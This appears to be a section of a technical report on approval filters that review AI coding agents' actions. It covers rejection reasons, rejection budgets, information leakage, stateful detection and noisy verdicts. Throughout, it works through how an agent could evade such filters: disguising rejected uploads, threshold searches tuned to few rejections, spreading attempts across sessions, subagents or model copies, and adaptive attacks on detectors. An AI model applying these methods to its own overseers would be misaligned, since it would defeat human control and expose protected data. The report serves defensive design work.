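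Faking success works badly because an agent needs the output of one command to choose the next. It can also check the result of an action, for example by listing the contents of a shared folder to see whether its file is there. If the filter faked a successful upload, the agent might tell the user that the partner firm had received the report. Giving no message works badly too. In the trial by Ma and colleagues, agents that received no message ran into further rejections more often than those that received a reason, and attacks succeeded only when agents received no message.

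So in practice, an operator can withhold only the reason. In the example with 45 rules, withholding it makes a searching agent use between 6 and 23 more queries. This is a real obstacle if the filter stops the agent after a few rejections, but otherwise a minor one.

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, such as social networks, to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when they remove or restrict content as illegal or against their terms. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, its legal or contractual basis, and any use of automated tools. The duty does not apply to spam (deceptive high-volume commercial content).

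The exception fits the trade-off well. Someone who loses a single post needs the reason to correct it or appeal, whereas a spammer could use the reasons to adjust a large number of later messages. A platform can often recognise a spammer by volume. But an approval filter may face an agent that corrects one action and evades the filter with the next, so its operator can't easily decide which agents should be given reasons.

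### Giving part of the reason

The simplest compromise is to name a broad category, as Claude Code does in most sessions with labels such as "Data Exfiltration". *LEANGUARD* sorts failures into five categories, and naming only the category would add at most 2.3 bits of information to a verdict, instead of 5.5. But its category for missing authority includes both an exchange that the customer hasn't yet confirmed and somebody else's order. The agent can fix the first by asking the customer but can't fix the second, so it can't tell from the label alone what to do.

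A short list of reasons can still be useful if each one describes what is wrong with the action. The filter built by Ma and colleagues has only nine rules, so naming one adds at most 3.2 bits of information. But its reasons seem to have helped agents recover, probably because they describe how the action departs from the user's request.

Another possibility is to give reasons only for faults that the agent can fix. The researchers behind LEANGUARD sorted 1,613 rejections by what it would have taken to correct them:

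| What the agent needed | Rejections |
|---|---|
| A different tool | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as checking the customer's identity | 298 |
| Different values in the same call | 252 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
| Nothing, because the policy forbids the action | 153 |

A filter that followed this policy would explain 1,269 of these rejections and leave 344 unexplained. Agents would learn that an unexplained rejection means they should stop, which is useful in itself. The filter by Sun and colleagues works similarly. Its refusals end the task, so an agent can act on the feedback only when the filter asks for an update. In 93% of those cases, one revision was enough to reach a final answer.

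Unfortunately, an agent can often disguise the faults that it can fix. The home addresses in the sales report are an example, and this design would name them as the reason for the rejection.

The operator can instead send the reason to a person. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that first gives the agent corrective feedback and lets it retry. If the retries run out, the filter blocks the action permanently and forwards the whole history to a human, including every reason it gave. The filter mainly catches mistakes such as missing arguments. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells an agent platform.

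An operator who is more worried about evasion could reverse the order, telling the user the reason immediately and the agent only that the action was rejected. The Codex snapshot contained 7 rejections in 10,000 actions, few enough for one user to read. But the agent would have to wait for the user's answer after each rejection, and approval filters exist largely so that agents can work unattended.

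The filter can also propose a safe alternative, as Anand and colleagues' filter does. The LEANGUARD researchers wrote a program that looks for a small change to a rejected call that preserves what the user wanted, and proves that the policy would accept the result. They ran it on the recorded rejections after the trial, so no agent received its suggestions. It found a change for 88 of the 252 rejections that needed only different values, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Most of the changes sent a refund to the original payment method. Agents had found the same change by themselves in 22 of the 88 cases, and they completed the task in 16 of those, compared with 7 of the other 66. However, agents that find the right change may just be better at the task.

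A suggestion also leaks information. The program tries at most 32 candidates, so its choice conveys no more than 5 bits, but the agent also receives an accepted action very close to a rejected one, which is a convenient starting point for the searches that Lowd and Meek described.

If a filter responds to a rejected action by suggesting a version it would approve, an agent that wants to finish its task has little reason to keep looking for a way past the filter. If agents mostly evade filters because disguising an action takes less effort than fixing it, offering the fix removes much of their reason to evade. It would not satisfy an agent whose goal is the harmful part of the action. A filter that misses some harmful actions could also recommend one of them.

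## Limiting attempts and making rejections costly

Even if an agent learns nothing from a rejection, it can try again, and each attempt is another chance for the filter to miss the harm. Codex and Claude Code therefore both have a rejection budget, the number of rejections an agent can receive before the system stops it or calls a human.

### Retrying without learning

If a filter misses a share *m* of harmful actions and every attempt is independent of the others, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

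1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*

In tests by Trębacz and colleagues, Codex's reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions. At that rate, an agent would get at least one such action past the reviewer 26% of the time within 3 attempts, 64% within 10 and 87% within 20.

These figures are too high for an agent that keeps submitting the same action, because the verdicts aren't independent. A deterministic filter gives the same verdict every time, so repeating a request achieves nothing. Even if the verdicts vary somewhat, the filter will nearly always catch some harmful actions and nearly always miss others. Let *q* be the miss rate for one harmful action, and let *m* be the average of *q* over all harmful actions. The probability of success within *k* attempts is then the average of 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. This curve flattens as *q* rises, so its average can't exceed 1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*.

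| How the filter comes to miss 9.7% of harmful actions | Success within 3 attempts | Success within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has the same 9.7% chance | 26% | 64% |
| 5% of actions always pass, and the rest pass 4.9% of the time | 18% | 43% |
| 9.7% of actions always pass, and the rest never do | 9.7% | 9.7% |

An agent that changes its action between attempts can do better than the first row. Suppose it has ten versions of an upload, and a deterministic filter accepts exactly one of them. If the agent picks a version at random each time, it has a 65% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. If it remembers which versions it has tried and skips them, it is certain to succeed within ten. An agent that also works out why earlier versions failed improves its odds with every attempt. If its chances on three attempts are 10%, 20% and 30%, it succeeds about half the time, compared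 with 27% if they stay at 10%.

### The limits in Codex and Claude Code

According to OpenAI's manual as of May 2026, Codex stops a turn, meaning the agent's work on one user message, after 3 consecutive rejections or after 10 among the last 50 reviews in that turn. Any outcome other than a rejection resets the consecutive count. Three rejections in a row suggest that the agent is stuck on one action, whereas 10 in 50 suggest that the filter keeps rejecting its actions throughout its work. Because the second limit covers only the last 50 reviews, a long turn can still accumulate many more than 10 rejections if they are spread out.

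In Claude Code, the limits are 3 consecutive rejections or 20 in total, and users can't change them. Anthropic's documentation still listed these numbers in November 2026. When a session reaches either limit, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in question. The total count persists for the whole session and resets only after it reaches 20.

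*Claude Code Auto Mode*, a third-party note on the product, reports a stricter rule in effect since September 22, 2026, under which auto mode rejects an action once, explains why and doesn't retry it. This rule probably applies only when a separate safety check refuses the classifier's own request, so that the classifier never reaches a verdict. Anthropic's documentation distinguishes these rejections from ordinary ones, and they don't count toward either limit. After an ordinary rejection, the agent can still look for another approach.

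A more important change affects unattended runs. In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code ended such a run when it reached a limit, because there was nobody to ask. By November, Claude Code let the run continue unless the operator had connected a tool that could answer permission prompts. The rejected action doesn't run, but the agent can keep proposing others. Anthropic's changelog (2026) lists a similar setting, added on November 6, that rejects any action that would otherwise wait for a user's answer and lets the turn continue. These changes prevent a few false alarms from ending a long job, but they also let the agent continue after 20 correct rejections.

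In an interactive session, a human decides what happens when the agent reaches the limit, and people may be a weaker check than the filter. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. However, a prompt that follows several rejections is much rarer than the routine prompts in that study, so users may read it more carefully. Users do seem to review some decisions closely, since they reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of ordinary permission prompts.

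### How many bits a budget allows

A rejection budget also limits how much the verdicts can reveal. Without a budget, an agent that makes *n* requests could receive any of 2^*n* sequences of verdicts. If at most *b* of the verdicts can be rejections, the number of possible sequences is at most

C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *b*)

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* requests the filter rejects. For 10 rejections in 50 requests, the sum is about 13.4 billion. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 34, so the verdicts carry at most 34 bits instead of 50.

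The reduction is modest because the agent learns from which requests the filter rejected, and 10 rejections can be spread among 50 requests in a great many ways. An agent doing ordinary work learns far less, because at the rejection rate in the Codex snapshot, 50 verdicts carry at most about 4 bits.

Over a long run, a fixed limit on total rejections leaks less information about the filter than a limit over a rolling window. If an agent makes 1,000 requests, a total limit of 20 rejections leaks at most 138 bits, while a limit of 10 rejections in any 50 requests leaks up to about 630.

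If the total number of rejections is fixed, extra requests give the agent little more information. With three rejections allowed, it can learn up to about 14 bits from 50 requests and 17 bits from 100. Once requests far outnumber rejections, doubling the requests adds only about one bit per allowed rejection.

### Finding a threshold with three rejections

An agent can come close to these maximums only if it chooses its requests carefully. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that a search with few rejections is the same problem as a well-known puzzle about dropping eggs from a building. The solver has a few eggs and must find the highest floor from which an egg survives the fall. A broken egg corresponds to a rejection by the filter. A solver with plenty of eggs can use bisection, but one with a single egg has to start at the bottom and go up floor by floor, because a broken egg ends the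 search.

Suppose a filter rejects any command that deletes more than *T* records, and the agent has 20 requests and 3 rejections with which to find *T*. Let *g*(*n*, *b*) be the largest number of possible thresholds that the agent can tell apart with *n* requests and *b* rejections. After the first request, *n* − 1 requests remain. If the filter accepted it, the agent still has *b* rejections, and otherwise it has *b* − 1. Therefore

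*g*(*n*, *b*) = *g*(*n* − 1, *b*) + *g*(*n* − 1, *b* − 1)

with *g* equal to 1 when no requests or no rejections remain. The solution is the same sum of C(*n*, *i*) as before, so for a threshold the agent can extract every bit that the budget allows. For 20 requests and 3 rejections the sum is 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,351.

The agent begins by asking to delete 191 records. If the filter rejects this, *T* must be between 0 and 190, which leaves 191 possibilities, the most the agent can tell apart with 19 more requests and 2 more rejections. If the filter accepts, 1,160 possibilities remain, the most the agent can tell apart with 19 more requests and 3 rejections.

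With no limit on rejections, 20 requests would be enough for about a million possible thresholds, so the budget makes the search roughly 800 times coarser. But a search that can distinguish 1,351 thresholds is still precise enough for most purposes. The number of requests needed to find one of 1,000 possible thresholds falls steeply as the budget grows:

| Rejections in the budget | Requests needed, at most |
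|---|---|
| 1 | 999 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 4 | 13 |
| No limit | 10 |

A limit on rejections is much more effective when there is also a limit on requests. An agent allowed only one rejection but unlimited requests can still find any threshold by approaching it slowly from the accepted side. If only requests are limited, the agent can use bisection, which needs few of them. An agent allowed 20 requests and 3 rejections can distinguish 1,351 thresholds. Cutting the request limit to 10 reduces that number to 176, while cutting the rejection limit to 1 instead reduces it to 21.

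When a filter accepts an agent's request, though, the action runs, so the agent can approach a threshold from the accepted side only if the intermediate actions are harmless, reversible, or ones it would have taken anyway.

### Searches that avoid rejections

Spammers and people who upload banned images have long faced penalties for rejected attempts. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that researchers have measured the cost of evasion wrongly by counting all queries equally. A platform hardly notices an ordinary photo, but it may suspend an account that uploads several banned ones. They propose the measure

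cost = *Q*_total × *c*₀ + *Q*_rejected × *c*_rejected

where the *Q*s count all queries and rejected queries, *c*₀ is the small cost of making any query, and *c*_rejected is the much larger extra cost of a rejection.

In tests on ImageNet, where the image's original label counted as a rejection, the usual searches had between 50% and 84% of their queries rejected. A search that tries to learn as much as possible from each query should have about half of them rejected. RayS and Boundary had higher rates, 74% and 84%, because they test many changes that don't help. If each query had an even chance of rejection, an agent would on average reach three rejections in a row after 14 queries and its tenth rejection after 20.

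Debenedetti and colleagues then redesigned the searches to avoid rejections. To measure the distance to the boundary, a redesigned search starts on the accepted side and moves toward the original image in small steps until the first rejection. A two-stage version takes large steps until the first rejection, goes back one step, and continues in small steps until the second. The search can also stop before any rejection, once it is clear that a new direction is better than the old one.

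The table compares some of the redesigned searches with their originals on ImageNet:

| Search | Rejections cut by a factor of | Accepted queries multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| RayS, two stages, stopping early | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| RayS, one stage, stopping early | 2.37 | 3.42 |
| OPT, two stages | 4.09 | 4.62 |
| OPT, one stage | 7.25 | 352 |
| HopSkipJump, one stage | 1.56 | 1,419 |

The first modified version of RayS is better than the original in both respects, so the original was wasteful. In the other cases, the searcher gets fewer rejections but needs more accepted queries. HopSkipJump gains little because it uses most of its queries to check single points near the boundary, and about half of those checks end in rejection however the searcher orders them. To reduce rejections, the researchers had to replace the checks with full distance measurements, which take many more queries.

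Even the redesigned searches needed far more rejections than an approval filter normally allows. The commercial detector of sexual images rejected 79 of the 311 queries made by the new RayS and 172 of the 225 made by the original. The detector's operator didn't penalise rejections, but Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that under a rule like Meta's, which restricts an account for a day after seven violations, the new search would have needed 12 accounts and the original 25.

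### Balancing accepted and rejected queries

A searcher who focuses only on avoiding rejections can end up making so many accepted queries that they become the greater burden. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) illustrate this in *Rewriting the Budget* with a platform that suspends an account after 10 violations and allows each account 2,400 posts a day. The redesigned HopSkipJump makes about a million accepted queries for every 100 rejected ones. The 100 rejections would use up 10 accounts, while the million accepted posts would use up about 400 if the searcher opened a new account whenever one reached its daily limit. On such a platform, the limit on ordinary posts would stop this search long before the limit on violations did.

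Salmani and colleagues therefore minimise the total cost for any ratio between the two prices. If an accepted query costs 1 and a rejected one costs *c**, the total is

*N*_accepted + *c** × *N*_rejected

Bisection minimises this when *c** is 1. For a higher *c**, their search divides the remaining interval in the ratio 1 : *c**, with the smaller part on the accepted side. If a rejection costs nine times as much as an acceptance, the next query lies a tenth of the way from the accepted end, and the filter will accept it nine times out of ten if all positions of the boundary are equally likely. As *c** grows without limit, the search becomes the step-by-step approach, which uses a single rejection. When *c** is 1,000, bisection costs about 2.5 times as much as their search.

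They also reduced the number of rejections from checks near the boundary by checking points around a centre slightly inside the accepted region, rather than around the boundary itself. The search gives each rejection more weight to compensate for there being fewer of them. Together, the two changes improved on earlier searches by up to 40% in some settings. They also outperformed the redesigned HopSkipJump in tests that penalised rejections extremely heavily, which is the case Debenedetti and colleagues had built it for.

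A heavier penalty for rejections changes how an agent searches as well as how much it can search. An agent that responds to the penalty will stay closer to what it knows the filter accepts. Operators will then see fewer rejections in the log for each bit the agent learns, so a low rejection rate is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

The rejection limits in Codex and Claude Code don't affect the agent equally at each rejection. After the first, the agent has to do little more than retry, while the one that reaches the limit can end the turn or bring in the user. During training, a developer could make the effect more even by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each rejection. Like any reward based on verdicts, the penalty would favour disguised actions as much as acceptable ones. It would probably work better if asking the user didn't lower the reward, because an agent that doubted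 whether an action was acceptable would then have less reason to risk a rejection or look for a disguise.

### What the limit should count

A limit on rejections has to apply to some unit, such as a turn or a session, and an agent can get around the limit if it can easily start a new unit. Codex counts rejections within a turn, so the next user message starts a new count. Claude Code keeps its total for a session. Neither count covers what an agent carries over in stored memory. Cao and colleagues' agent with persistent memory needed a median of 34.5 sessions to satisfy a simulated investor. At three rejections per session, such an agent could record about 100 rejections over that many sessions without exceeding the limit in any of them.

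A large session can also contain several agents. Claude Code's main agent can delegate work to subagents, and the classifier also reviews their actions. If a system gave each subagent its own rejection limit, the main agent could get more attempts by delegating the same job several times, even if it delegated only to save time. A session limit should therefore count rejections across all the session's agents.

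A limit on each task would suit the problem better, because an agent evades a filter to achieve a particular result. If the filter had rejected the upload of the sales report three times, a fourth attempt the next day in a new session would count towards the same limit, while unrelated rejections would not. But the system would have to recognise that two requests serve the same purpose, even when the agent has renamed the file and chosen another destination.

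Social networks usually apply limits per account. Accounts are easy to identify, but a searcher can buy or open more of them, which is why Debenedetti and colleagues use the number of accounts as a measure of cost. An agent's account normally belongs to a user or company that doesn't want to evade anything, so the agent can't simply open another. But at the rate in the Codex snapshot, a company whose agents take a million actions a day would see about 700 rejections daily in normal operation. An account limit would therefore have to apply to the rate of rejections rather than the number, and a single persistent agent could easily go unnoticed because it would barely change the average.

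The broadest unit is the model. Copies of a model can run in thousands of sessions at once, and they can pool what they learn if they share a memory or if the developer later trains the model on their transcripts. Suppose 20 copies each attempt the same harmful action once. If the attempts were independent and the filter missed 9.7% of such actions, there would be an 87% chance that at least one succeeded, although no copy would have more than one rejection. The real chance would probably be lower because copies of the same model tend to make similar attempts.

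During training, limiting the rejections in each session does almost nothing to reduce the total number the model learns from. If a developer trains a model on 10,000 tasks, with eight sessions per task and a limit of three rejections per session, up to 240,000 rejections can influence the same weights. To limit what the model learns about the filter, the developer has to limit how many verdicts reach the training process as a whole.

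### The cost to honest work

A tight budget interrupts agents that have done nothing wrong. The March version of Claude Code's classifier, with its 17% miss rate and 0.4% false alarm rate, allows a rough comparison. If verdicts were independent, total budgets of different sizes would have these effects:

| Rejections before the run stops | Harmful action that eventually passes | Honest run stopped, 100 reviewed requests | Honest run stopped, 1,000 reviewed requests |
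|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 33% | 98% |
| 3 | 43% | 0.8% | 76% |
| 10 | 84% | under 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 98% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

No fixed limit on rejections works well for every length of run. A limit of three would be reasonable for a run with 100 reviewed requests, but would stop most honest runs with 1,000. Even a limit of 20 would stop about half of honest runs by the time they reached 5,000. A rolling window avoids this problem because old rejections stop counting, but this also lets an agent collect more feedback about the filter over a long run.

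Anthropic gives a similar argument for letting the agent continue after a rejection. If every false alarm ended the session, even a 0.4% rate would be a serious problem for long tasks, but now a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. Stopping for a human also partly defeats the filter's purpose of reducing interruptions. OpenAI reports that Codex sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval.

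False alarms tend to come in clusters. An agent may need a company's internal package registry all day, and a filter that doesn't recognise the registry will reject every request to use it, so the agent can get three rejections in a row within a minute. Anthropic advises users that repeated rejections of the same destination usually mean the classifier lacks context. The table therefore probably understates how often a limit on consecutive rejections stops honest work, but in these cases asking the user is often the right response, since the user can supply the missing context.

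How the user supplies it affects the budget. In Claude Code, the user can add the registry to a list of trusted destinations. This prevents the same false alarm from recurring and doesn't give the agent more attempts at anything else. Codex lets the user approve one retry of the exact action the reviewer rejected. The approval doesn't extend to similar actions. The reviewer sees the approval but can still reject the retry if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of rejection.

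## Detecting a search from the sequence of requests

A rejection budget does little against an agent that approaches the decision boundary from the accepted side with hundreds of nearly identical requests. A stateful defence stores past requests, compares each new one with them, and raises an alarm when requests are too similar, whether or not the filter accepted them.

### Measuring the distance to earlier requests

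*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes an early detector of this kind, which protects an image classifier. A neural network, the encoder, turns each image into a list of 256 numbers, and the detector stores only these lists, separately for each user account. Chen and colleagues trained the encoder to produce similar lists for an image and a slightly rotated, shifted or brightened copy of it, and dissimilar lists for different images.

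For each new query *x*, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries *xᵢ* from the same account and averages their distances from *x*:

average distance = (1/50) Σ ‖*E*(*x*) − *E*(*xᵢ*)‖

where *E* is the encoder. If the average falls below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm, and the operator can close the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary photographs, sent in random order, would raise an alarm. Averaging over more neighbours allows a higher threshold at the same false alarm rate, but the gain levels off at around 50. The cost of this choice is that an account can send 50 queries before any alarm is possible.

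Two standard searches always succeeded eventually despite the detector, but one triggered 288 alarms on average and the other 6,377, and the searcher would lose an account with each alarm. Chen and colleagues then attacked their own detector by altering each image before sending it, so that successive queries looked less alike. The most effective version, in which a second neural network learned which alterations to make, succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 alarms. A detector that compared images pixel by pixel, without the encoder, would have raised only 12.

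### Fingerprints shared by all accounts

Closing accounts achieves little if a searcher can easily open new ones. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, therefore keep one store for all accounts and reject near-copies instead of banning whoever sent them. Comparing every image with millions of others would take too long, so Blacklight reduces each image to a short fingerprint:

1. It rounds the brightness values to coarse steps, which removes very small changes.
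2. It puts all the values in a row and slides a window of 20 values along it. A small image with 3,072 values gives 3,053 windows.
3. It adds a secret value to each window and applies a hash function, which produces a number that nobody can convert back into the original values.
4. It keeps the 50 highest of these numbers as the fingerprint.
5. It raises an alarm if more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of any earlier query.

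Changing one brightness value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 windows, so a near-copy keeps almost all of the original's fingerprint. Unrelated photographs' fingerprints have very little in common. The searcher doesn't know the secret value, so can't predict which windows the fingerprint will include.

Li and colleagues tested five searches on four image collections. Blacklight detected every search, usually after 2 to 7 queries, or 19 to 48 for one slow search, with a false alarm rate below 0.1%. When it rejected the near-copies, no search succeeded within 100,000 queries. Li and colleagues could compare Blacklight with the design by Chen and colleagues on only one collection. There, the same searches succeeded against the Chen design 78% to 100% of the time, because the searcher continued from a new account after each ban.

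Blacklight empties its store once a day. A searcher could stop at each rejection and resume the next day, but the fastest search would then take 1,092 days. This protection depends on searches being long, since an agent that needs only five attempts could spread them over five days. To imitate a much more efficient searcher, Li and colleagues thinned their recorded searches to 10 queries each. Blacklight still detected more than 90% of three kinds of search, but only 48% and 31% of the other two.

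### How searches adapted

A detector that rejects near-copies is also a filter, so a searcher can learn from its rejections how similar queries can be without being rejected. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, built searches that use this information to keep their queries far enough apart. Standard searches had succeeded 0% of the time against Blacklight, but on each of the three image collections tested, at least one adapted search succeeded at least 99% of the time. Blacklight still increased the number of queries needed, though not by much. One common search needed about 1,500 queries on small images, compared with about 900 against a classifier with no defence.

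A stricter threshold for Blacklight raised false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every adapted search still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Feng and colleagues also re-examined the per-account detector and found that newer, faster searches could defeat it with 2 to 21 accounts. In a preliminary test on text, Blacklight cut the success rate of a word-substitution search from 100% to 0%, but adapting the search raised it to 78%. The adapted search changed a fifth of the words on average, so some texts may have lost their original meaning.

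Chen and colleagues had already calculated that a searcher who chooses queries optimally learns about 5.6 bits of information about the encoder from each closed account, after 68 queries on average. The operator can reduce this to at most 4.4 bits by waiting to close the account until its number of queries reaches a power of two, provided that no account sends more than about a million queries. The operator of an approval filter can more simply send the alarm to a person and leave the verdicts unchanged. The agent then learns nothing from the alarm until somebody intervenes.

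Some detectors use signals besides similarity. *MalProtect* (2023) reports that, in tests on malware classifiers, searches evaded earlier stateful defences more than 60% of the time in most cases, but evaded its own detector at most about 18% of the time.

### Why false alarms limit detection

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, prove that a detector based on similarity can't catch more widely spaced searches without risking more false alarms. A simplified version of their argument assumes that the encoder preserves distances exactly. Let *M* be the average distance between two ordinary requests, and let *τ* be the distance below which the detector raises an alarm. By Markov's inequality, at most a share *M*/*τ* of ordinary pairs can be farther apart than *τ*. These are the only ordinary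 pairs that don't cause a false alarm, so if the false alarm rate is *a*, then 1 − *a* ≤ *M*/*τ*, and therefore

*τ* ≤ *M* ÷ (1 − *a*).

The detector misses any search whose queries are farther apart than *τ*. An operator can raise *τ* by accepting more false alarms, but *τ* shrinks in proportion to *M*. The detector therefore works best where ordinary requests differ greatly from one another.

A searcher can respond by spacing queries more widely. Hooda and colleagues found that this made the queries harder to detect but gave the searcher a poorer estimate of which way to move. This trade-off probably constrains an agent less, because an agent doesn't have to estimate a direction from tiny changes. It can switch to a different tool and a different file format at once and still learn something from the verdict.

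False alarm rates of 0.1% were possible because ordinary photographs are very different from one another. An honest coding agent, however, may run the same tests after every edit and install a dozen packages with almost the same command. These similar requests make its *M* small, so a detector has to use a low threshold or accept many false alarms.

### Detectors for prompts and agent actions

Newer detectors apply the idea to language models. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, which looks for users who try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions through a series of related questions. AdvGuard links each query to the most similar earlier one in the session if their similarity exceeds a threshold calibrated on 10,000 ordinary queries. It then adds up the similarities within each cluster of linked queries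 and passes clusters with unusually high totals to a neural network that classifies them by their shape.

The shape matters because clusters with very different shapes can have the same total. In a chain, each query resembles the one before it, while in a star, many queries resemble a single earlier one. The network learned from labelled examples which patterns tend to come from attacks, though neither shape proves bad intent. On a collection of real conversations, AdvGuard flagged 6.7% of harmless queries when it used only the totals. Adding the network reduced this to 3.2%, and AdvGuard still caught all hostile queries. In tests on other mixed traffic, it caught 91% to 100% of hostile queries and flagged at most 3.4% of harmless ones.

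AdvGuard analyses a cluster only once it contains 30 queries. Until then, a classifier judges each query separately. With Codex's limit of three consecutive rejections, a search would rarely produce 30 related requests unless the reviewer accepted most of them. Stateful detection therefore helps approval filters most against searches whose requests are mostly accepted and searches that continue over many sessions.

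Researchers have also built detectors that look for mistakes in agents' actions. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) checks whether a plan fits its task and has a sensible structure, and takes 32 milliseconds per check. *TrajAD* (2026) looks for faults such as endless loops and redundant actions, and can return the agent to the step where it went wrong. Neither detector targets agents searching for a way past a filter, though a clumsy search might well look like a loop.

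### Honest repairs raise the same alarm

An agent that repairs a rejected action usually sends a near-copy of it. In the extreme case, the agent obtains a missing confirmation and sends exactly the same call again. Nayan and colleagues point out that people who edit a text or improve a program step by step also produce large clusters of similar queries.

Similarity between requests is also a poor measure of how much an agent is learning about the filter. In the LEANGUARD trial, agents often repeated a rejected call unchanged. An exact repeat sets off a similarity alarm, but the agent learns nothing new from it if the filter is deterministic.

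False alarms matter more when searches are rare. Suppose that 1% of sequences are searches, where a sequence is all the requests an agent makes for one task. Suppose also that a detector catches 95% of the searches and wrongly flags 2% of the honest sequences. Out of 10,000 sequences, 100 are searches, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 honest sequences, so only 95 of its 293 alarms, about a third, are correct.

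The share of correct alarms changes greatly with the share of searches and the false alarm rate:

| Sequences that are searches | Correct alarms at 2% false alarms | Correct alarms at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84% | 99% |
| 1% | 32% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 4.5% | 49% |

We don't know which row applies to agents. A detector that uses only similarity probably can't achieve the rate in the 0.1% column, because that rate comes from tests on photographs.

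The 2% false alarm rate is also an average, and the rate can be much higher among honest agents that revise a rejected action. If 5% of honest sequences contain a rejection followed by a near-copy, and all the false alarms come from these, the detector flags 40% of them. Checking only sequences with a rejection wouldn't help, because the same 293 alarms would remain.

An operator who stopped every flagged agent would therefore stop many that were complying with the filter. If the alarms also lowered the agent's reward during training, the agent could learn to avoid small corrections and make larger changes, including disguises that look less like the original request. Alarms that are right a third of the time are still useful to a human reviewer, who could find 95 of the 100 searches by reading 293 of the 10,000 sequences.

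Defenses that respond automatically to similar requests have the same weakness. Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, use a small model to rewrite each prompt before a chatbot receives it. Whenever the chatbot refuses a prompt, they train the small model further so that the chatbot also refuses slight variations of that prompt. This works well when every variation is a request for the same harmful thing. With an approval filter, the slight variation may be an action the agent has corrected, and the filter would then keep rejecting it.

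### Comparing the effects of requests

To separate repair from evasion, a detector has to compare what the requests would do. After the filter rejects the sales report with the home addresses, the agent's next request could be any of these:

| Next request | Resembles the rejected one | Still sends the addresses |
|---|---|---|
| The same upload without the address sheet | Yes | No |
| The same upload with the sheet renamed | Yes | Yes |
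| An email with the addresses pasted into the text | No | Yes |
| A calendar invitation to the partner firm | No | No |

A similarity detector would flag the first two requests, even though one is a repair, and miss the email. A detector that looks for the addresses would flag the renamed sheet and the email.

The system could do this by recording the harm behind each rejection, even if it tells the agent nothing, and checking later requests in the same task for that harm. This check could catch a disguise that the filter missed because its task is easier. The filter had to detect anything wrong with the file, while the later check only has to detect any of several hundred known addresses. Fingerprints suit this task, and Li and colleagues note that programmers had long used them to find copied source code and spam. They would find the addresses under a new sheet name or in an email, but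 not in an encrypted file, which the system would have to block or refer to a person.

Other harms need other comparisons. For a deletion, the system can compare which records would be deleted, whatever command the agent uses. If the filter rejected an action because the user hadn't permitted it, the system has to check whether the user has since given permission, because the action itself may not change. Harms that depend on judgement, such as a message that would mislead a customer, are the hardest to compare. For these, the follow-up check may make the same mistakes as the filter.

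Even an imperfect check of effects would make the alarms much more reliable. If it confirmed 90% of the correct alarms in the base-rate example and cleared 90% of the false ones, about 86 correct alarms and 20 false ones would remain. About 81% of the alarms would then be correct, but another 9 or 10 searches would go undetected.

### Storage, privacy and separate accounts

Storing requests is cheap. Chen and colleagues estimated that if a user sent images to a commercial service at its maximum rate for 100 hours, the stored encodings would fill 5.5 gigabytes and cost the provider about 14 cents a month. At the rate in the Codex snapshot, a company whose agents take a million actions a day would send about 72,000 of them to review. Encodings of the same size for a day's requests would fill about 37 megabytes.

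Privacy is a greater problem, particularly for a detector that compares effects. The system has to keep some record of the home addresses to recognise them again, so its store of rejected requests would accumulate the passwords and personal data that the filter is meant to protect. Storing hashes, as Blacklight does, lets the system find a match without keeping readable text. This protects long passages better than short items, because anyone who obtained both the hashes and the secret value could test every possible phone number. Deleting the records when a task ends limits the damage from a leak, but also lets an agent with stored memory resume its search in a later task.

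Searches spread over several accounts or sessions create a similar conflict. AdvGuard compares queries only within a session, and Nayan and colleagues exclude cooperation between accounts from the attacks they consider. Blacklight can detect these searches by keeping all users' queries in a single store, which works for photographs because two honest users rarely submit almost the same picture. Agents at different companies routinely send the same installation commands, so a shared store of their requests would raise constant false alarms. It would also require the provider to compare one customer's confidential work with another's. A separate store for each company would avoid most of these comparisons and still cover all the company's sessions and subagents. However, it would miss copies of the same model searching for the same weakness at different companies.

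## Randomised verdicts

An operator could make each verdict less informative by randomising it. Unlike a detector, which has to store and compare past requests, this requires no records and affects every copy of a model equally. In the simplest scheme, the filter reaches its verdict as usual and then reverses it with probability *ρ*. An agent that receives a rejection then cannot be sure that anything was wrong with its action.

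### How noise slows a search

Under this scheme, a verdict carries at most

1 − *H*(*ρ*)

bits, where *H* is the binary entropy. This is 0.53 bit at *ρ* = 0.1 and 0.12 bit at *ρ* = 0.3, compared with 1 bit for a reliable verdict. At *ρ* = 0.5 the verdict is a coin toss, so the agent learns nothing, but the filter is also useless. With less noise than that, the agent can still learn everything that reliable verdicts would reveal, only more slowly. To find one of 1,000 possible thresholds, even the best method needs about 19 queries at *ρ* = 0.1 and 84 at *ρ* = 0.3, instead of 10.

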